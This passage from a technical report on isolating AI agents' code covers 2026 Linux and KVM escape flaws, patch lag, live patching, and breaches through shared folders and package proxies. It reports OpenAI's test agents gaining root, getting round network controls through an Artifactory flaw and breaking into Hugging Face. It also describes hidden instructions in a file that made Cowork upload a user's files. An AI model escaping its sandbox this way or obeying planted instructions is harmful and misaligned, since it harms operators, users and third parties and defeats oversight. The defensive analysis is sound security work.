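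The jailer would not stop the leak or the crash, because both happen in the host kernel while Firecracker is working normally. Giving each sandbox its own network namespace doesn't help either, since the same kernel code handles the packets in every namespace. The jailer is still useful against flaws in Firecracker itself, but it is not a substitute for the kernel patch.

### Why AWS said EC2 was unaffected

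Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that Vercel's notice to Yibelo described an escape from a microVM to an "EC2 host". But AWS said in a bulletin on 15 October that EC2, Lambda and its container service Fargate were not affected, and that customers of these services did not need to act.

The two companies were referring to different software. The "EC2 host" in the notice was a Linux system that Vercel controlled, while AWS was describing the systems it runs itself. On a bare-metal machine, AWS supplies the hardware and the customer runs the operating system, so an EC2 customer who runs microVMs on such a machine, as Vercel does, has to install a fixed host kernel and restart. Anyone who read only AWS's statement that no action was required could easily have missed this.

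AWS also handles network traffic for ordinary EC2 machines on dedicated Nitro cards instead of in a Linux kernel on the host. This probably explains why those machines were safe, but not why Lambda was, since Lambda uses Firecracker. iTnews does not give AWS's reason. AWS may have fixed Lambda's hosts before the announcement, since Desde Linux reports that Vercel had notified other affected providers. Lambda's network may also differ from Vercel's in a way that blocks the attack.

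### Severity scores of 9.3 and 8.8

The Linux kernel's CVE team rated PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Red Hat, Amazon and the Linux distributor SUSE rated it 8.8 (important). According to iTnews, the scores differ because the lower one assumes the attacker has some privileges inside the guest. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* describes the required privileges as high.

The difference hardly matters to an operator who runs agents' code. Under the threat model, the attacker already has root in the guest, so even the strictest version of the requirement offers no protection.

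Both ratings concern an attacker who can already run code in a guest, and nobody can exploit the flaw just by sending packets across the internet. That limits the danger for a company that runs only its own software in virtual machines. But a company that sells sandboxes lets strangers run code in them, so it should treat either score as urgent.

### Giving the guest less network code to attack

The kernel patch adds a check in five places that makes Linux drop packets whose checksum instructions point into the IPv4 header. Its author, Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, calls it "a defence in depth measure", and a fuller check of the instructions as packets enter the kernel is still to come. Yibelo believes that PwnEscape belongs to a new class of attacks on Linux networking. One flaw can't establish that, but because the fix is partial, operators have good reason to reduce how much of this code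 a guest can reach. The evidence for the alternatives is mostly indirect.

A guest without a network card cannot send packets to the host's network code. This suits an agent that only analyses a file, but most agents need to install packages or contact other services. For these, an operator can connect Firecracker's host socket to a proxy, a host program that makes approved connections for the guest. The host kernel then builds the packets and their headers itself. However, programs in the guest have to support the proxy, and some network protocols won't work through it. The proxy also has to interpret requests from hostile code, so the operator has to confine and patch it too.

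Operators can run the network code in a confined process. libslirp gives the guest normal networking without passing its checksum instructions to the host kernel, but Trail of Bits' agent used flaws in the library in both of its completed escapes. gVisor's Sentry, which is written in Go, is a safer version of the same idea, and the sandboxed program cannot normally attach checksum instructions for the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in either design first gains control of an ordinary process, which the operator can restrict, whereas PwnEscape gives access to kernel memory. The main drawback is slower networking, because another program has to process all the traffic.

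The VMM can stop offering checksum offload, so that a normal guest calculates its own checksums. A hostile guest may still attach offload instructions to a packet, so the VMM has to remove them or reject the packet. Guests also use more processor time on each packet, and large transfers may slow down noticeably because other offload features depend on this one. Most agents need far less network speed than Firecracker provides, so many operators could accept a considerable loss.

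Clubic, citing the news site Heise, reports that the German hosting company Hetzner took a related emergency measure, installing a temporary protection with eBPF. This Linux feature runs small checking programs inside the kernel. Hetzner's choice suggests that operators can filter this traffic without replacing the whole kernel, though Clubic gives no figures for the effect on speed. Another German company, Netcup, began restarting its hosts to install the fix.

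The host can assign its physical network card to a small virtual machine and send all the guests' traffic through it. The Xen hypervisor and Qubes OS, a desktop system built on Xen, support this arrangement. An attacker who exploited a flaw like PwnEscape would then control the networking machine instead of the host. They could still interrupt every customer's connection and read any unencrypted traffic. The operator has to patch a second kernel and give it memory and processor time, and each packet takes a longer path. The guests' packets also have to reach the networking machine without going through the host's own internet code, or the design adds little protection.

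Leaving out the network card is best when the task allows it. For agents that need a connection, refusing checksum offload is probably the easiest improvement, if the VMM allows this. Refusing it would have blocked PwnEscape, but the host kernel would still handle the guest's packets and could have other flaws. A company with many unrelated customers has more reason to move packet handling into a confined process or a separate machine.

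### How the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol

Yibelo told The Hacker News that his team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the "primary reasoning engine" in a system called Omega-Pwn. The system recorded hypotheses, code paths and failed attempts so the research could continue over long sessions. The researchers directed the investigation, challenged the model's findings and tested the interesting ones on their own machines.

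pwn.ai says it found the flaw in three days, according to Clubic, and iTnews reports the company's claim that the model's fees came to less than $700. These are the finder's own figures. The fees do not include the researchers' time, their test machines or the cost of developing their tools. It is also unclear whether they cover the later work on a full escape. A single successful search doesn't show what an attacker should expect to pay, because other participants presumably spent money and found nothing.

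Human direction may explain much of the difference between PwnEscape and two other tests. The model that Vercel's technology chief used before the challenge did not escape, and the agent that Trail of Bits ran against Firecracker only froze the host. These tests used different models and methods, so the comparison is loose. PwnEscape is good evidence that skilled researchers using a current model can quickly find a serious host flaw, but much weaker evidence that an agent could do so alone from inside its sandbox.

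Rediscovering a flaw is easier once somebody has hinted at its location. Adel Ka, who leads a security team at the AI company Perplexity, claimed to have rediscovered PwnEscape in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the reward. Cybernews reports that the single word "VirtIO" was enough for Ka's AI assistant. Yibelo acknowledged that rediscovery became much easier once developers were discussing the problem on public mailing lists. Even a brief announcement can therefore help attackers before most operators have a patch to install.

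The reward drew criticism. One engineer claimed that the flaw would sell for $1 million on the underground market, but nobody has substantiated that figure. Google's kvmCTF offers larger rewards, but only for flaws in KVM, so PwnEscape would probably not have qualified. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, suggested a fund for flaws that affect the whole industry. Such a fund could encourage more research into the host's network code, which cloud companies rely on but none of them owns.

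## How fast hosts were patched in 2026

Linux developers accepted a fix for PwnEscape on 8 October 2026. SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on their packages at the end of the month, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. An operator who relied on one of those packages could not yet install a fix. Patch lag therefore includes both the wait for a usable package and the time the operator then takes to get it running on every host.

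### From a private report to a running kernel

A researcher who finds a kernel flaw normally reports it privately to the developers who maintain the affected code and to the kernel's security team. They agree on a patch, often merge it into a subsystem's own code first, and then merge it into mainline, the main version of Linux that Linus Torvalds maintains. Other developers copy the patch into the stable kernels, older versions that receive only fixes. Each distribution builds a package from one of these, and cloud companies put the package into their host images. The operator then installs the package or image and restarts the host. A host keeps running the old kernel until it restarts, so OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium's advisory on Januscape, reminds administrators to restart.

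Zapscape has the most complete timeline of the recent flaws (The Hacker News, 2026). Kim reported the flaw on 11 July, and developers posted and merged the patch on 21 July. On 1 August, the report went to linux-distros, a private mailing list for distribution maintainers, under an embargo that required members to keep the details secret for five days. Kim published the flaw and an exploit on 6 August, when Debian still listed the kernels in three of its stable releases as vulnerable and only its unstable development branch had the fix.

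The patch had been public for 16 days by then, and for the first 11 the distributions had received no warning through the list. Anyone can compare the kernel's code before and after a patch, so a patch can reveal a flaw even if its description never mentions security. Zapscape's patch moves one check from before KVM reclaims some memory to after, and an expert could work out from this what used to go wrong.

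Kernel developers do not see it as their job to warn people during this gap. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the maintainer who defended the kernel's high CVE count, wrote, "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over." *Re: Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), a reply on the public mailing list oss-security, respectfully disagreed and suggested improvements, first to the rules on whom researchers should contact.

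Distributions cannot easily spot urgent patches on their own. The kernel's CVE team usually assigns a CVE number about a month after a fix appears in a release. Severity scores help little, because many flaws get high scores. On 25 April, the team scored 168 flaws, all between 7.1 and 9.8 out of 10. Copy Fail, which Theori announced four days later, was among them with a score of 7.8.

### Six flaws, date by date

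| Flaw | Private report | Mainline fix | Public disclosure | Public exploit | Earliest dated distribution fix | Cloud provider's rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Unknown | About 1 April | 29 April | By 5 May | 5 May (Amazon Linux live patch) | AWS: Kubernetes host image 5 May, Fargate planned for 15 to 19 May |
| Dirty Frag | 29–30 April | 5 May for the ESP flaw, unknown for the RxRPC flaw | 7 May | 7 May | By 11 May (Amazon Linux) | AWS: host images planned by 19 May, Fargate by 25 May |
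| ITScape | Unknown | 5 June | 10 June | 10 June | Unknown | Unknown |
| Januscape | Unknown | June, day unknown | 6 July | 6 July (crash only) | 20 July (Amazon Linux 2) | Unknown |
| Zapscape | 11 July | 21 July | 6 August | 6 August | By 6 August (Debian unstable) | Unknown |
| PwnEscape | Before 3 October | 14 October | Mid-October | Method described in October, release of full code unknown | By the end of October (Debian, Amazon Linux, Proxmox) | Netcup and Hetzner acted in October, days unknown |

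The mainline dates for Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and ITScape are approximate because they come from the dates on the patches, and a patch can take several days to move from a subsystem's code into mainline. PwnEscape's patch took six days, according to Cybernews. The package dates are upper limits, since another distribution may have released a fix sooner.

A fix for Copy Fail existed about four weeks before the flaw was announced. On 30 April, users of Amazon's Kubernetes service asked for a patched host image, and AWS support staff replied that they had no patch and no date for one. ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal blog, reports that the image arrived six days after the disclosure and that somebody had published a container escape before then. AWS published its first general bulletin on the flaw on 6 May.

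Services that AWS runs for its customers took longer. In *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), first published on 13 May, AWS promised Copy Fail patches for the current version of Fargate by 15 May and for an older version by 19 May. AWS may have missed or beaten these dates. If it met them, the last Fargate hosts received the fix 20 days after the disclosure. The oss-security mailing list archive shows another public exploit for Copy Fail on 18 May, one day before the later deadline.

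Dirty Frag's embargo failed within hours. Help Net Security reports that Kim sent patches to the public kernel networking mailing list when he reported the flaws, and gave the distributions the details privately on 7 May. The same day, somebody else published an exploit for one of the two flaws. Kim then released everything with the distributions' agreement. On 8 May, Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in *Re: Dirty Frag* (2026) that the latest stable kernels fixed the ESP flaw but no released kernel fixed the RxRPC flaw. The University of Cologne found no official patches for most distributions that day.

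Much of the delay for Copy Fail seems to have come from a lack of attention. The ESP patch of 5 May was in stable kernels by 8 May and in Amazon Linux by 11 May, according to AWS, at most six days later. Copy Fail's patch, by contrast, took about 34 days to reach the Amazon Linux live patch, and for most of that time few people knew it mattered.

Not every publicly known vulnerability was fixed quickly, though. Januscape became public on 6 July, and AWS released its first fixed Amazon Linux kernels between 20 and 27 July, while others still had no fix. On 11 July, Arnold (2026) announced in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that Ubuntu users could protect themselves by changing settings.

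Vercel's chief executive confirmed PwnEscape, a KVM zero-day, when it had no CVE number or published details, according to Cybernews. Developers accepted the patch five days later, and Gerke lists seven stable kernels that include it.

### Replacing code in a running kernel

Live patching removes the restart from the end of this process. The compiler leaves a few spare bytes at the start of most Linux kernel functions, originally for tools that trace what the kernel is doing. A live patch is a kernel module with a corrected copy of the faulty function. When the operator loads it, the kernel uses the spare bytes to redirect every new call from the old function to the corrected one.

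Some programs may be in the middle of the old function at that moment. Linux therefore switches programs to the new code one at a time, and only when a program is not inside any function that the patch replaces. This stops a program from running a mix of old and new code. If a program waits inside an old function for a long time, the patch stays incomplete until the program leaves that function.

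Live patching suits a fix that adds or moves a check, as the patches for Zapscape and PwnEscape do. It is much harder to use for a fix that changes how the kernel arranges data, because the running kernel's memory already holds objects in the old arrangement and the unpatched functions still rely on it. Live patching also can't redo work the kernel did only at startup, and some low-level functions lack the spare bytes it needs. Developers can sometimes rewrite the fix to avoid these problems, but this takes more time and testing.

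AWS released a live patch for Copy Fail on 5 May, six days after the disclosure. *ALAS2023LIVEPATCH-2026-127* (2026) covers only one build of Linux 6.18, on x86 and ARM machines, and works only if the operator has switched on live patching. AWS listed seven affected kernel series, from 4.14 to 6.18, but hosts on any other build could not use this patch. An operator who wants to rely on live patching should keep all hosts on one or two recent builds that the distribution still makes patches for.

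A live patch doesn't undo an earlier attack. Copy Fail changes the copies of files in the page cache, and those altered copies can stay in memory after the patch closes the flaw. A restart clears them, so if anyone could have used the flaw before the live patch, the operator should still restart the host soon afterwards.

### Emptying a host before the restart

Restarting a host stops every sandbox on it, so the operator needs to empty it first. One way is live migration, which moves a running guest to another host. The VMM copies the guest's memory while the guest keeps running, then recopies whatever the guest has changed. When little is left, it pauses the guest briefly, sends the rest with the guest's processor state, and starts the guest on the new host. The new host runs its own kernel and VMM, so the move can put the guest on a patched host kernel and a patched QEMU at the same time.

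For live migration, both hosts need compatible processors and access to the guest's disk, and the new host needs enough free memory. Copying can take much longer if the guest changes its memory very quickly. Firecracker doesn't offer live migration, so its operators have to use snapshots or wait for the sandboxes to finish.

Waiting for sandboxes to finish works well if they are short-lived, but spare capacity limits how fast a fleet can be patched. An operator with 100 hosts that can spare five at a time needs 20 rounds to empty them all. If a sandbox can last 12 hours, as in Lambda, each round may take 12 hours and the whole fleet ten days. With a one-hour limit, the fleet would take less than a day plus the time to restart the machines. An operator with more spare hosts could finish sooner, and one whose agents work for several days would need weeks.

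AWS's plans for SageMaker, its machine-learning service, show the same difference between short and long tasks. Training jobs started after 15 May would automatically get a kernel with the Copy Fail fix. Notebooks, which researchers often leave open for days, would get it only when the customer restarted them. AWS had also delivered fixes through newly launched tasks in November 2025, when runc had three serious flaws. AWS (2025) announced that all Fargate tasks launched after 5 November would include the corrected version of runc. It also planned to release new host images on 5 November.

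Replacing hosts, even every few hours, removes a flaw only if the new image contains the fix. ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre that runs a cloud for researchers, warned that newly created machines would also be vulnerable to Copy Fail until it released patched images. Until then, its users had to protect each new machine by hand. The image build should therefore fetch the latest kernel automatically, and the operator should check which kernel the new hosts are running.

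### Switching off a feature until the fix arrives

Turning a feature off is often the only protection during the first few days. The hosting company Latitude.sh blocked the module affected by Copy Fail in its server images for five versions of Debian and Ubuntu. *CVE-2026-31431 (CopyFail) mitigation applied to server images* says new servers were protected automatically, but customers with older servers had to run the commands to block it themselves.

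For Januscape, OSG advised administrators who could not patch immediately to consider disabling nested virtualisation. EGI (2026), an advisory from a federation of European computing centres, also gave commands for machines that run no guests. These commands unload KVM and prevent it from loading again, usually without a restart. This closes the route by which an ordinary user with access to KVM could become root, but hosts that have to run microVMs cannot use this method.

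The method works only for features that nobody needs. Most agents never use AF_ALG sockets or nested virtualisation, but they need a network for much of their work. Hetzner responded to PwnEscape by filtering the guests' traffic, which takes more skill than changing a setting and may slow the network.

An operator should also decide when, or whether, to turn the feature back on. The University of Cologne told administrators on 13 May to keep Dirty Frag's modules disabled even on patched kernels, because Fragnesia could still use the ESP code. If a feature isn't needed and disabling it has caused no problems, leaving it off permanently takes no further work.

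### An illustrative count of exposed days

A simple calculation shows how much these methods could reduce a host's exposure. Suppose *n* usable exploits for public flaws appear each year, each *d* days after the distribution publishes its fix, and the operator's patch lag is *L* days from the same date. If *L* is larger than *d*, the host is exposed for *L* − *d* days per flaw, or *n* × (*L* − *d*) days over a year. Otherwise it has no exposure. If the exploit appears before the fix, *d* is negative and even an operator who patches at once has some exposure.

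The right value of *n* depends on the host. The six flaws in the table became public in less than six months, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison announced two more kernel flaws in July, both with demonstrations. But no host was open to all of them. Hostile guests on an x86 host with nested virtualisation off could have used PwnEscape, but none of the three KVM flaws. A container host was open to Copy Fail, and in some configurations to Dirty Frag and later flaws. The example below assumes four exploits a year; this is not an estimate.

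| Patch lag | Exploit 7 days after the package | Exploit on the same day | Exploit 7 days before the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 8 | 36 |
| 14 days | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| 60 days | 212 | 240 | 268 |

Cutting the lag from 60 days to 14 saves 184 days a year in every column. Cutting it further, from 14 days to two, saves another 28 to 48 days, depending on the column. An operator who takes two months to restart hosts should therefore shorten that delay before spending money on same-day patching. A fixed weekly restart from the latest image would cut the average lag to about three and a half days.

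If attackers know of *z* unpublished flaws (zero-days) a year and can use each one for *w* days before a fix exists, the host is exposed for another *z* × *w* days, whatever its patch lag. One such flaw, usable for 30 days, raises the first column to 30, 58 and 242. At a lag of two days, all the remaining exposure then comes from the zero-day, so faster patching would not reduce it.

PwnEscape gives some idea of how long such a period can be. Vercel's challenge closed on 1 September, and developers accepted the patch on 8 October. If Yibelo found the flaw before the deadline, ordinary operators had no kernel fix for at least 37 days. Nobody has shown that an attacker also knew about the flaw. Desde Linux quotes the researchers as saying Vercel moved quickly to protect its own customers, so an operator who learns of a flaw early can sometimes act before a patch is ready.

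The calculation gives a number of exposed days, not the probability of an attack. It assumes that the exposed periods don't overlap. With 12 exploits a year and a lag of 60 days, it gives 720 days, so the periods must overlap, with about two usable flaws open at any time. It also treats every exploit as equally useful, although the public programs for ITScape and Zapscape would need more work before an attacker could use them against a real cloud.

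### How soon exploits follow fixes

The gap between the fix and the published exploit was five days for ITScape and 16 for Zapscape. These gaps mostly reflect the embargoes Kim agreed to, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an attacker could have worked from the patch alone. Kim also had more capable exploits for Januscape and ITScape than the ones he published.

Dirty Frag is better evidence of how fast an outsider can publish an exploit. The third party's exploit appeared two days after the date on the ESP patch, and about a week after Kim sent patches to the public list. The Record reports that nobody knows who published it. That person may have worked from the patches, found the flaw independently, or been given the details. In any of these cases, the distributions lost their head start, and operators could not have counted on a period after the fix without a public exploit.

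A published flaw can also lead people to similar ones. The first of the two July flaws that the University of Wisconsin–Madison describes was in the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol. A researcher submitted a demonstration of it on 4 July, and 12 days later somebody submitted the matching flaw in the IPv4 code, so operators who had already patched the first flaw had to patch again.

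AI tools are probably shortening these intervals. SandboxEscapeBench and Trail of Bits' tests showed that recent models can turn published flaws into working exploits, but neither measured the time from the patch's release, so they don't show how soon an attacker would have had an exploit.

STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* describes how an intern at the security company used AI to find a flaw in the kernel's packet scheduler, write a first test program and improve the exploit's timing. The finished exploit succeeded in all ten runs, each lasting between 9 and 111 seconds. It required unprivileged user namespaces. The intern found the AI weak at reasoning and had to rely on human judgement for the fine-tuning.

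The intern had prepared the exploit for a hacking contest in May but never got to show it, because three other entrants had already won all the prizes for Linux. The flaw was two to three years old, and another researcher had reported it two days before the contest. When several people with similar tools find an old flaw at about the same time, an attacker may well have found it too, which makes long embargoes riskier. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often such overlaps happen.

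Attackers soon used Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, but Januscape had no known attacks in July, and Clubic found no public evidence of malicious use of PwnEscape against production systems. Flaws that work from an ordinary account are useful against almost any Linux server, but an attack on a hypervisor is useful only where the attacker can run a guest on the same host as something valuable. Companies that sell sandboxes to the public give attackers that opportunity, so the lack of reported attacks should not reassure them much.

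### The objections to faster patching

Fast patching doesn't stop zero-days, as critics say. Januscape's use in kvmCTF and Trail of Bits' last escape both relied on flaws that had no published fix. That is a reason to add a second defence, but not much of a reason to patch slowly, because many more people can use a flaw once it is published.

The other objection is that hurried fixes cause new problems. Fragnesia seems to be a clear example, since Bonaccorso (2026), in *Re: Linux kernel LPE*, quotes Kim's finding that the flaw became exploitable only with the ESP patch of 5 May. But that patch came two days before the leak of 7 May, so the leak can't have rushed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes how researchers worked to produce fixes after the leak. Hosts that installed the ESP patch were exposed to the new flaw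 until the next update, but waiting would not have been safer, since attackers had a public exploit for the original flaw.

Hosts with less code avoided the problem. AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026) explains that Amazon Linux was unaffected because it doesn't include the module the exploit needs. Amazon Linux users could install the Dirty Frag fix without introducing the second vulnerability.

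Emergency tools can also stay installed after the emergency ends. In 2021, a severe flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, led AWS to write a program that patched running Java software. AWS's *CVE-2026-85656* (2026) disclosed in September that this program itself had a flaw that allowed command injection. Operators should remove such a tool once they have installed the ordinary fix.

Many operators worry more about an update that crashes their machines or breaks their customers' programs. They can limit the damage by installing the update on a few hosts first, running typical agent tasks there for a day or two, and keeping the previous image ready. In the calculation above, two extra days of testing would add at most eight exposed days a year. Turning off the affected feature during the test, where possible, would remove some of those days.

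Operators should also expect one update to be followed by more. When Kim (2026) announced ITScape, he recommended two further patches along with the main one, and PwnEscape's first patch is only a partial fix. In the notes on Zapscape, he expects more KVM flaws and advises operators to set up a patching process they can sustain. For a company that runs agents' code, that means emptying and restarting hosts every week, so that the staff are practised and the software is tested before an emergency comes.

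## Shared folders and package proxies: breaches that needed no hypervisor flaw

A virtual machine does not protect anything its operator shares with it, as Edera's test showed. Three more cases became public in July and August 2026, and none required a hypervisor flaw. Two are reported flaws, one involving Anthropic's Claude Cowork and the other Kata Containers. The third was a set of security tests at OpenAI that led to a real break-in at another company.

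### The Mac's disk inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that reads and edits files in folders the user connects to it. Until the summer, the code it wrote ran in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* describes the original design, in which the virtual machine could access only the chosen folder and a settings folder on the host.

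Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Accomplish AI, told The Hacker News that Cowork mounted the Mac's entire file system in the guest with write access and hid it from every guest user except root. The agent's code ran as an ordinary user behind a seccomp filter, so it normally had access only to the connected folder. But an attacker who became root in the guest could read and change any file that the Mac's logged-in user could, including cloud credentials and keys for logging into other machines.

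Both descriptions may be accurate. Anthropic was writing about the first version of the product, and perhaps only about what the agent's ordinary account could see.

The researchers became root through a published flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331). The flaw is in code that edits network packets and, like Copy Fail, lets a program change shared data in the page cache. The code requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which the agent could get because Cowork's guest let it create a user namespace. Yomtov says one short message to the agent was enough and no permission prompt appeared.

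Apple's virtualisation software and the file-sharing device worked as Cowork had configured them. Only the guest kernel kept the agent away from the rest of the disk, and the threat model assumes that an attacker can control that kernel. Anthropic states in its own post that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent had root in the guest, and if Accomplish AI is right, the limit to connected folders was not one of those two.

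The public evidence comes from one research team testing its own Mac. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis by a security company, reports no confirmed attacks and no list of affected versions. It adds that the researchers did not establish whether the attack works on Windows. The estimate of about 500,000 exposed Mac users is Accomplish AI's own.

### Did Anthropic fix it?

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix, according to details in The Hacker News's article, although the same article says at one point that the flaw was patched. The latest version of Cowork ran its tasks in the cloud by default, so people who kept the default no longer used the vulnerable virtual machine. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that anyone who still ran the agent locally remained exposed unless they hardened the set-up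 themselves.

Anthropic has since reduced that group. According to its help page *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, individual subscribers can now run a task locally only if they started it on the device before 6 October 2026, but organisations with existing desktop installations can still use local sessions. Anthropic doesn't state there whether it has changed the mount or updated the guest kernel, so those organisations should ask about both before relying on the virtual machine.

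The cloud design removes the weakness for those who use it. The agent's code runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and the user's disk is not mounted there. When the agent needs a local file, it sends a request to the desktop app, which allows access only to connected folders and checks the user's permissions each time. An agent that becomes root in the sandbox cannot switch off these checks, because they run on another machine.

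However, users' files now go to Anthropic's servers for processing, which some organisations will not accept. The desktop app also has to interpret requests from a sandbox that may be hostile, so a mistake in the app's checks could expose the disk again. Anthropic's May post describes one such mistake. If a program checks a file's path before following symbolic links, a link in an allowed folder can lead it to a file outside that folder.

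### Kata's file-sharing helper

Kata Containers can share host files with a guest through virtio-fs, a virtio device for shared folders. The guest places its file requests in shared memory, and a helper program on the host, virtiofsd, carries them out.

The helper parses requests from the guest, as QEMU's emulated devices do, and then opens and creates real files on the host. It is a separate process, so it needs its own confinement. A seccomp filter on the VMM doesn't restrict it, and neither does a sandbox built only for the VMM, such as Firecracker's jailer. An operator who checks only the VMM could easily conclude that the host is well protected, even though the guest has a direct connection to a much more powerful program.

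In one configuration, Kata started its file-sharing helper, virtiofsd, as root with its sandbox and seccomp filter switched off, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026). An attacker with root in the guest could bypass the guest's file-sharing driver and send requests straight to the helper. For one kind of request, the helper accepted a location outside the shared folder, which let the attacker create links elsewhere on the host and eventually run commands there as root. INCIBE lists a severity of 9.2 out of 10.

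Confining the helper would probably have made the same mistake harmless. Its own sandbox is meant to hide the rest of the host's disk, so it couldn't have reached a location outside the shared folder. An account without administrator rights couldn't have created files in the system folders either.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-44210, came from what Kata allowed by default, rather than from an error in how virtiofsd handled the guest's requests. A person who creates a pod in Kubernetes can attach annotations, which are short settings that other software reads. By default, Kata let an annotation add any option to virtiofsd's command line. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) describes how an attacker could use this to share the host's whole disk with the guest, then open the disk from inside the guest using a second annotation that Kata also allowed by default. The result resembles what Accomplish AI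 found in Cowork, except that in Kata the attacker could request it.

Code inside an existing pod cannot set annotations, so an agent that only runs scripts could not have used this flaw. But an agent with permission to create pods could have, as could a customer of any sandbox company that passes customers' pod settings to Kata unchecked.

The severity rating published through GitHub for this flaw is 5.8 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database gives 9.9 (critical). The GitHub rating lists serious harm to other systems but none to Kata itself, and it uses a newer version of the same scoring system that gives less weight to harm of that kind. For anyone who runs sandboxes, 9.9 is the better guide, because those other systems include the host, which matters most. An operator who installs updates in order of severity and relied on the 5.8 rating could have left this one for weeks.

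Kata's developers fixed both flaws in version 3.31.0, which was out by 23 July, when the entry for CVE-2026-44210 appeared. An operator who installed it then was already safe from CVE-2026-47243 when that flaw became public on 7 August.

### The package proxy at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' containers had no direct internet access but could contact Artifactory, a package proxy that fetched software libraries for them. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, from 8 July the agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found exposed credentials for Hugging Face. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

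On 9 July, two agents separately became root in the virtual machine around their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. OpenAI doesn't report a hypervisor flaw at any stage.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that sandboxed code that takes over a service can reach everything the service can. Artifactory could contact the whole internet, so anyone who controlled it could too. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, recommends that operators block proxy functions that downloads don't use and let the proxy contact only the package registries it serves. It also advises them to watch for unusual requests and to protect any service that untrusted code can reach as if that service were exposed to the internet.

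Limiting the proxy's outbound connections would probably have helped most. OpenAI had already blocked some of Artifactory's functions after an earlier intrusion, but the agents found others to misuse. If Artifactory had been able to contact only a few registries, the same flaw would have given the agents far less access.

An outside report on Cowork showed that even a short list of permitted destinations can allow data theft. The sandbox was allowed to contact Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. A file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key led the agent to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. Every connection went to an approved address, so the network filter let the data through. Anthropic concluded that every function available at an allowed address is part of the attack surface.

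Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token. For local sessions, this proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker with root in the guest might bypass it. Cloud sessions send their traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which is safer.

### Would a smaller device list or faster patching have helped?

| Case | Smaller device list | Faster patching | Most direct remedy |
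|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Only if it left out the shared-folder device | It could have stopped this attack, but not one through the next guest kernel flaw | Share only the connected folders |
| Kata, CVE-2026-47243 | Yes, if it left out virtio-fs | Yes, if the update came before an attack | Confine the helper and don't run it as root |
| Kata, CVE-2026-44210 | Yes, if it left out virtio-fs | Yes, if the update came before an attack | Refuse annotations that change the helper's options |
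| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | No, because the flaw had no published fix | Limit what the proxy can contact |

A smaller device list would have helped only by removing the shared folder. Removing a sound card or a floppy controller would have made no difference. Firecracker has no device for sharing host folders, so a Kata installation that used Firecracker should not have had a virtiofsd to attack. But Cowork works on the user's own files, so its developers could not simply drop file access. They could have mounted only the connected folders, as Accomplish AI recommended, or made the larger mount read-only. The narrower mount is clearly better, because a read-only mount of the whole disk would still have exposed every password file on it.

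Patching could, in principle, have blocked the attack on Cowork. Techzine reports that developers patched pedit COW in mid-June, more than a month before Accomplish AI published its findings. But a usable package may not have existed, because Ubuntu still listed several of its kernel versions as vulnerable or in progress on 21 July, according to SOCRadar. Yomtov argues that "This isn't a patch-faster problem", since another flaw of the same kind is nearly always available. He is right about this design, because an up-to-date guest kernel makes the attack harder but shouldn't be the only protection for every file on the Mac.

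OpenAI's experience shows how briefly one fix can hold back capable agents. Agents had taken over Artifactory in June through a different flaw. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, brought up a rebuilt version with that route blocked on 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Anyone else who runs Artifactory for untrusted code should have installed that version at once, since the flaws were no longer secret.

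Faster patching might have prevented an attack at OpenAI that was separate from the Hugging Face breach. On 19 July, agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) to escape an Artifactory container and gain root on its host, then moved through the connected systems. The attack shows that a proxy's host needs the same kernel updates as a sandbox host.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines and has removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. Virtual machines alone would not have closed the route to Hugging Face if the guests could still reach the same proxy.

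### Treating shared files and services as attack surface

An operator should list the VMM's devices, every mounted folder, every host program that answers the guest's requests, and every network service the guest can contact. The list should also include whatever those services can contact, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet that way. The operator should then remove anything the task doesn't need.

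The safest way to give an agent files is on a virtual disk, as in Firecracker, instead of through a shared folder, though the program that copies the results out must treat them as hostile. If that is too inconvenient, the operator can share one project folder and make it read-only where the agent doesn't need to change anything. Cowork also offers a mode in which the agent can write files but not delete them. This limits accidents, but the agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting it.

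The limits must also be enforced outside the guest. A useful test is to become root in a sandbox and see which files and addresses are reachable. A tester with a legitimate way to become root in a local Cowork session would have found that they could reach the Mac's disk without any exploit.

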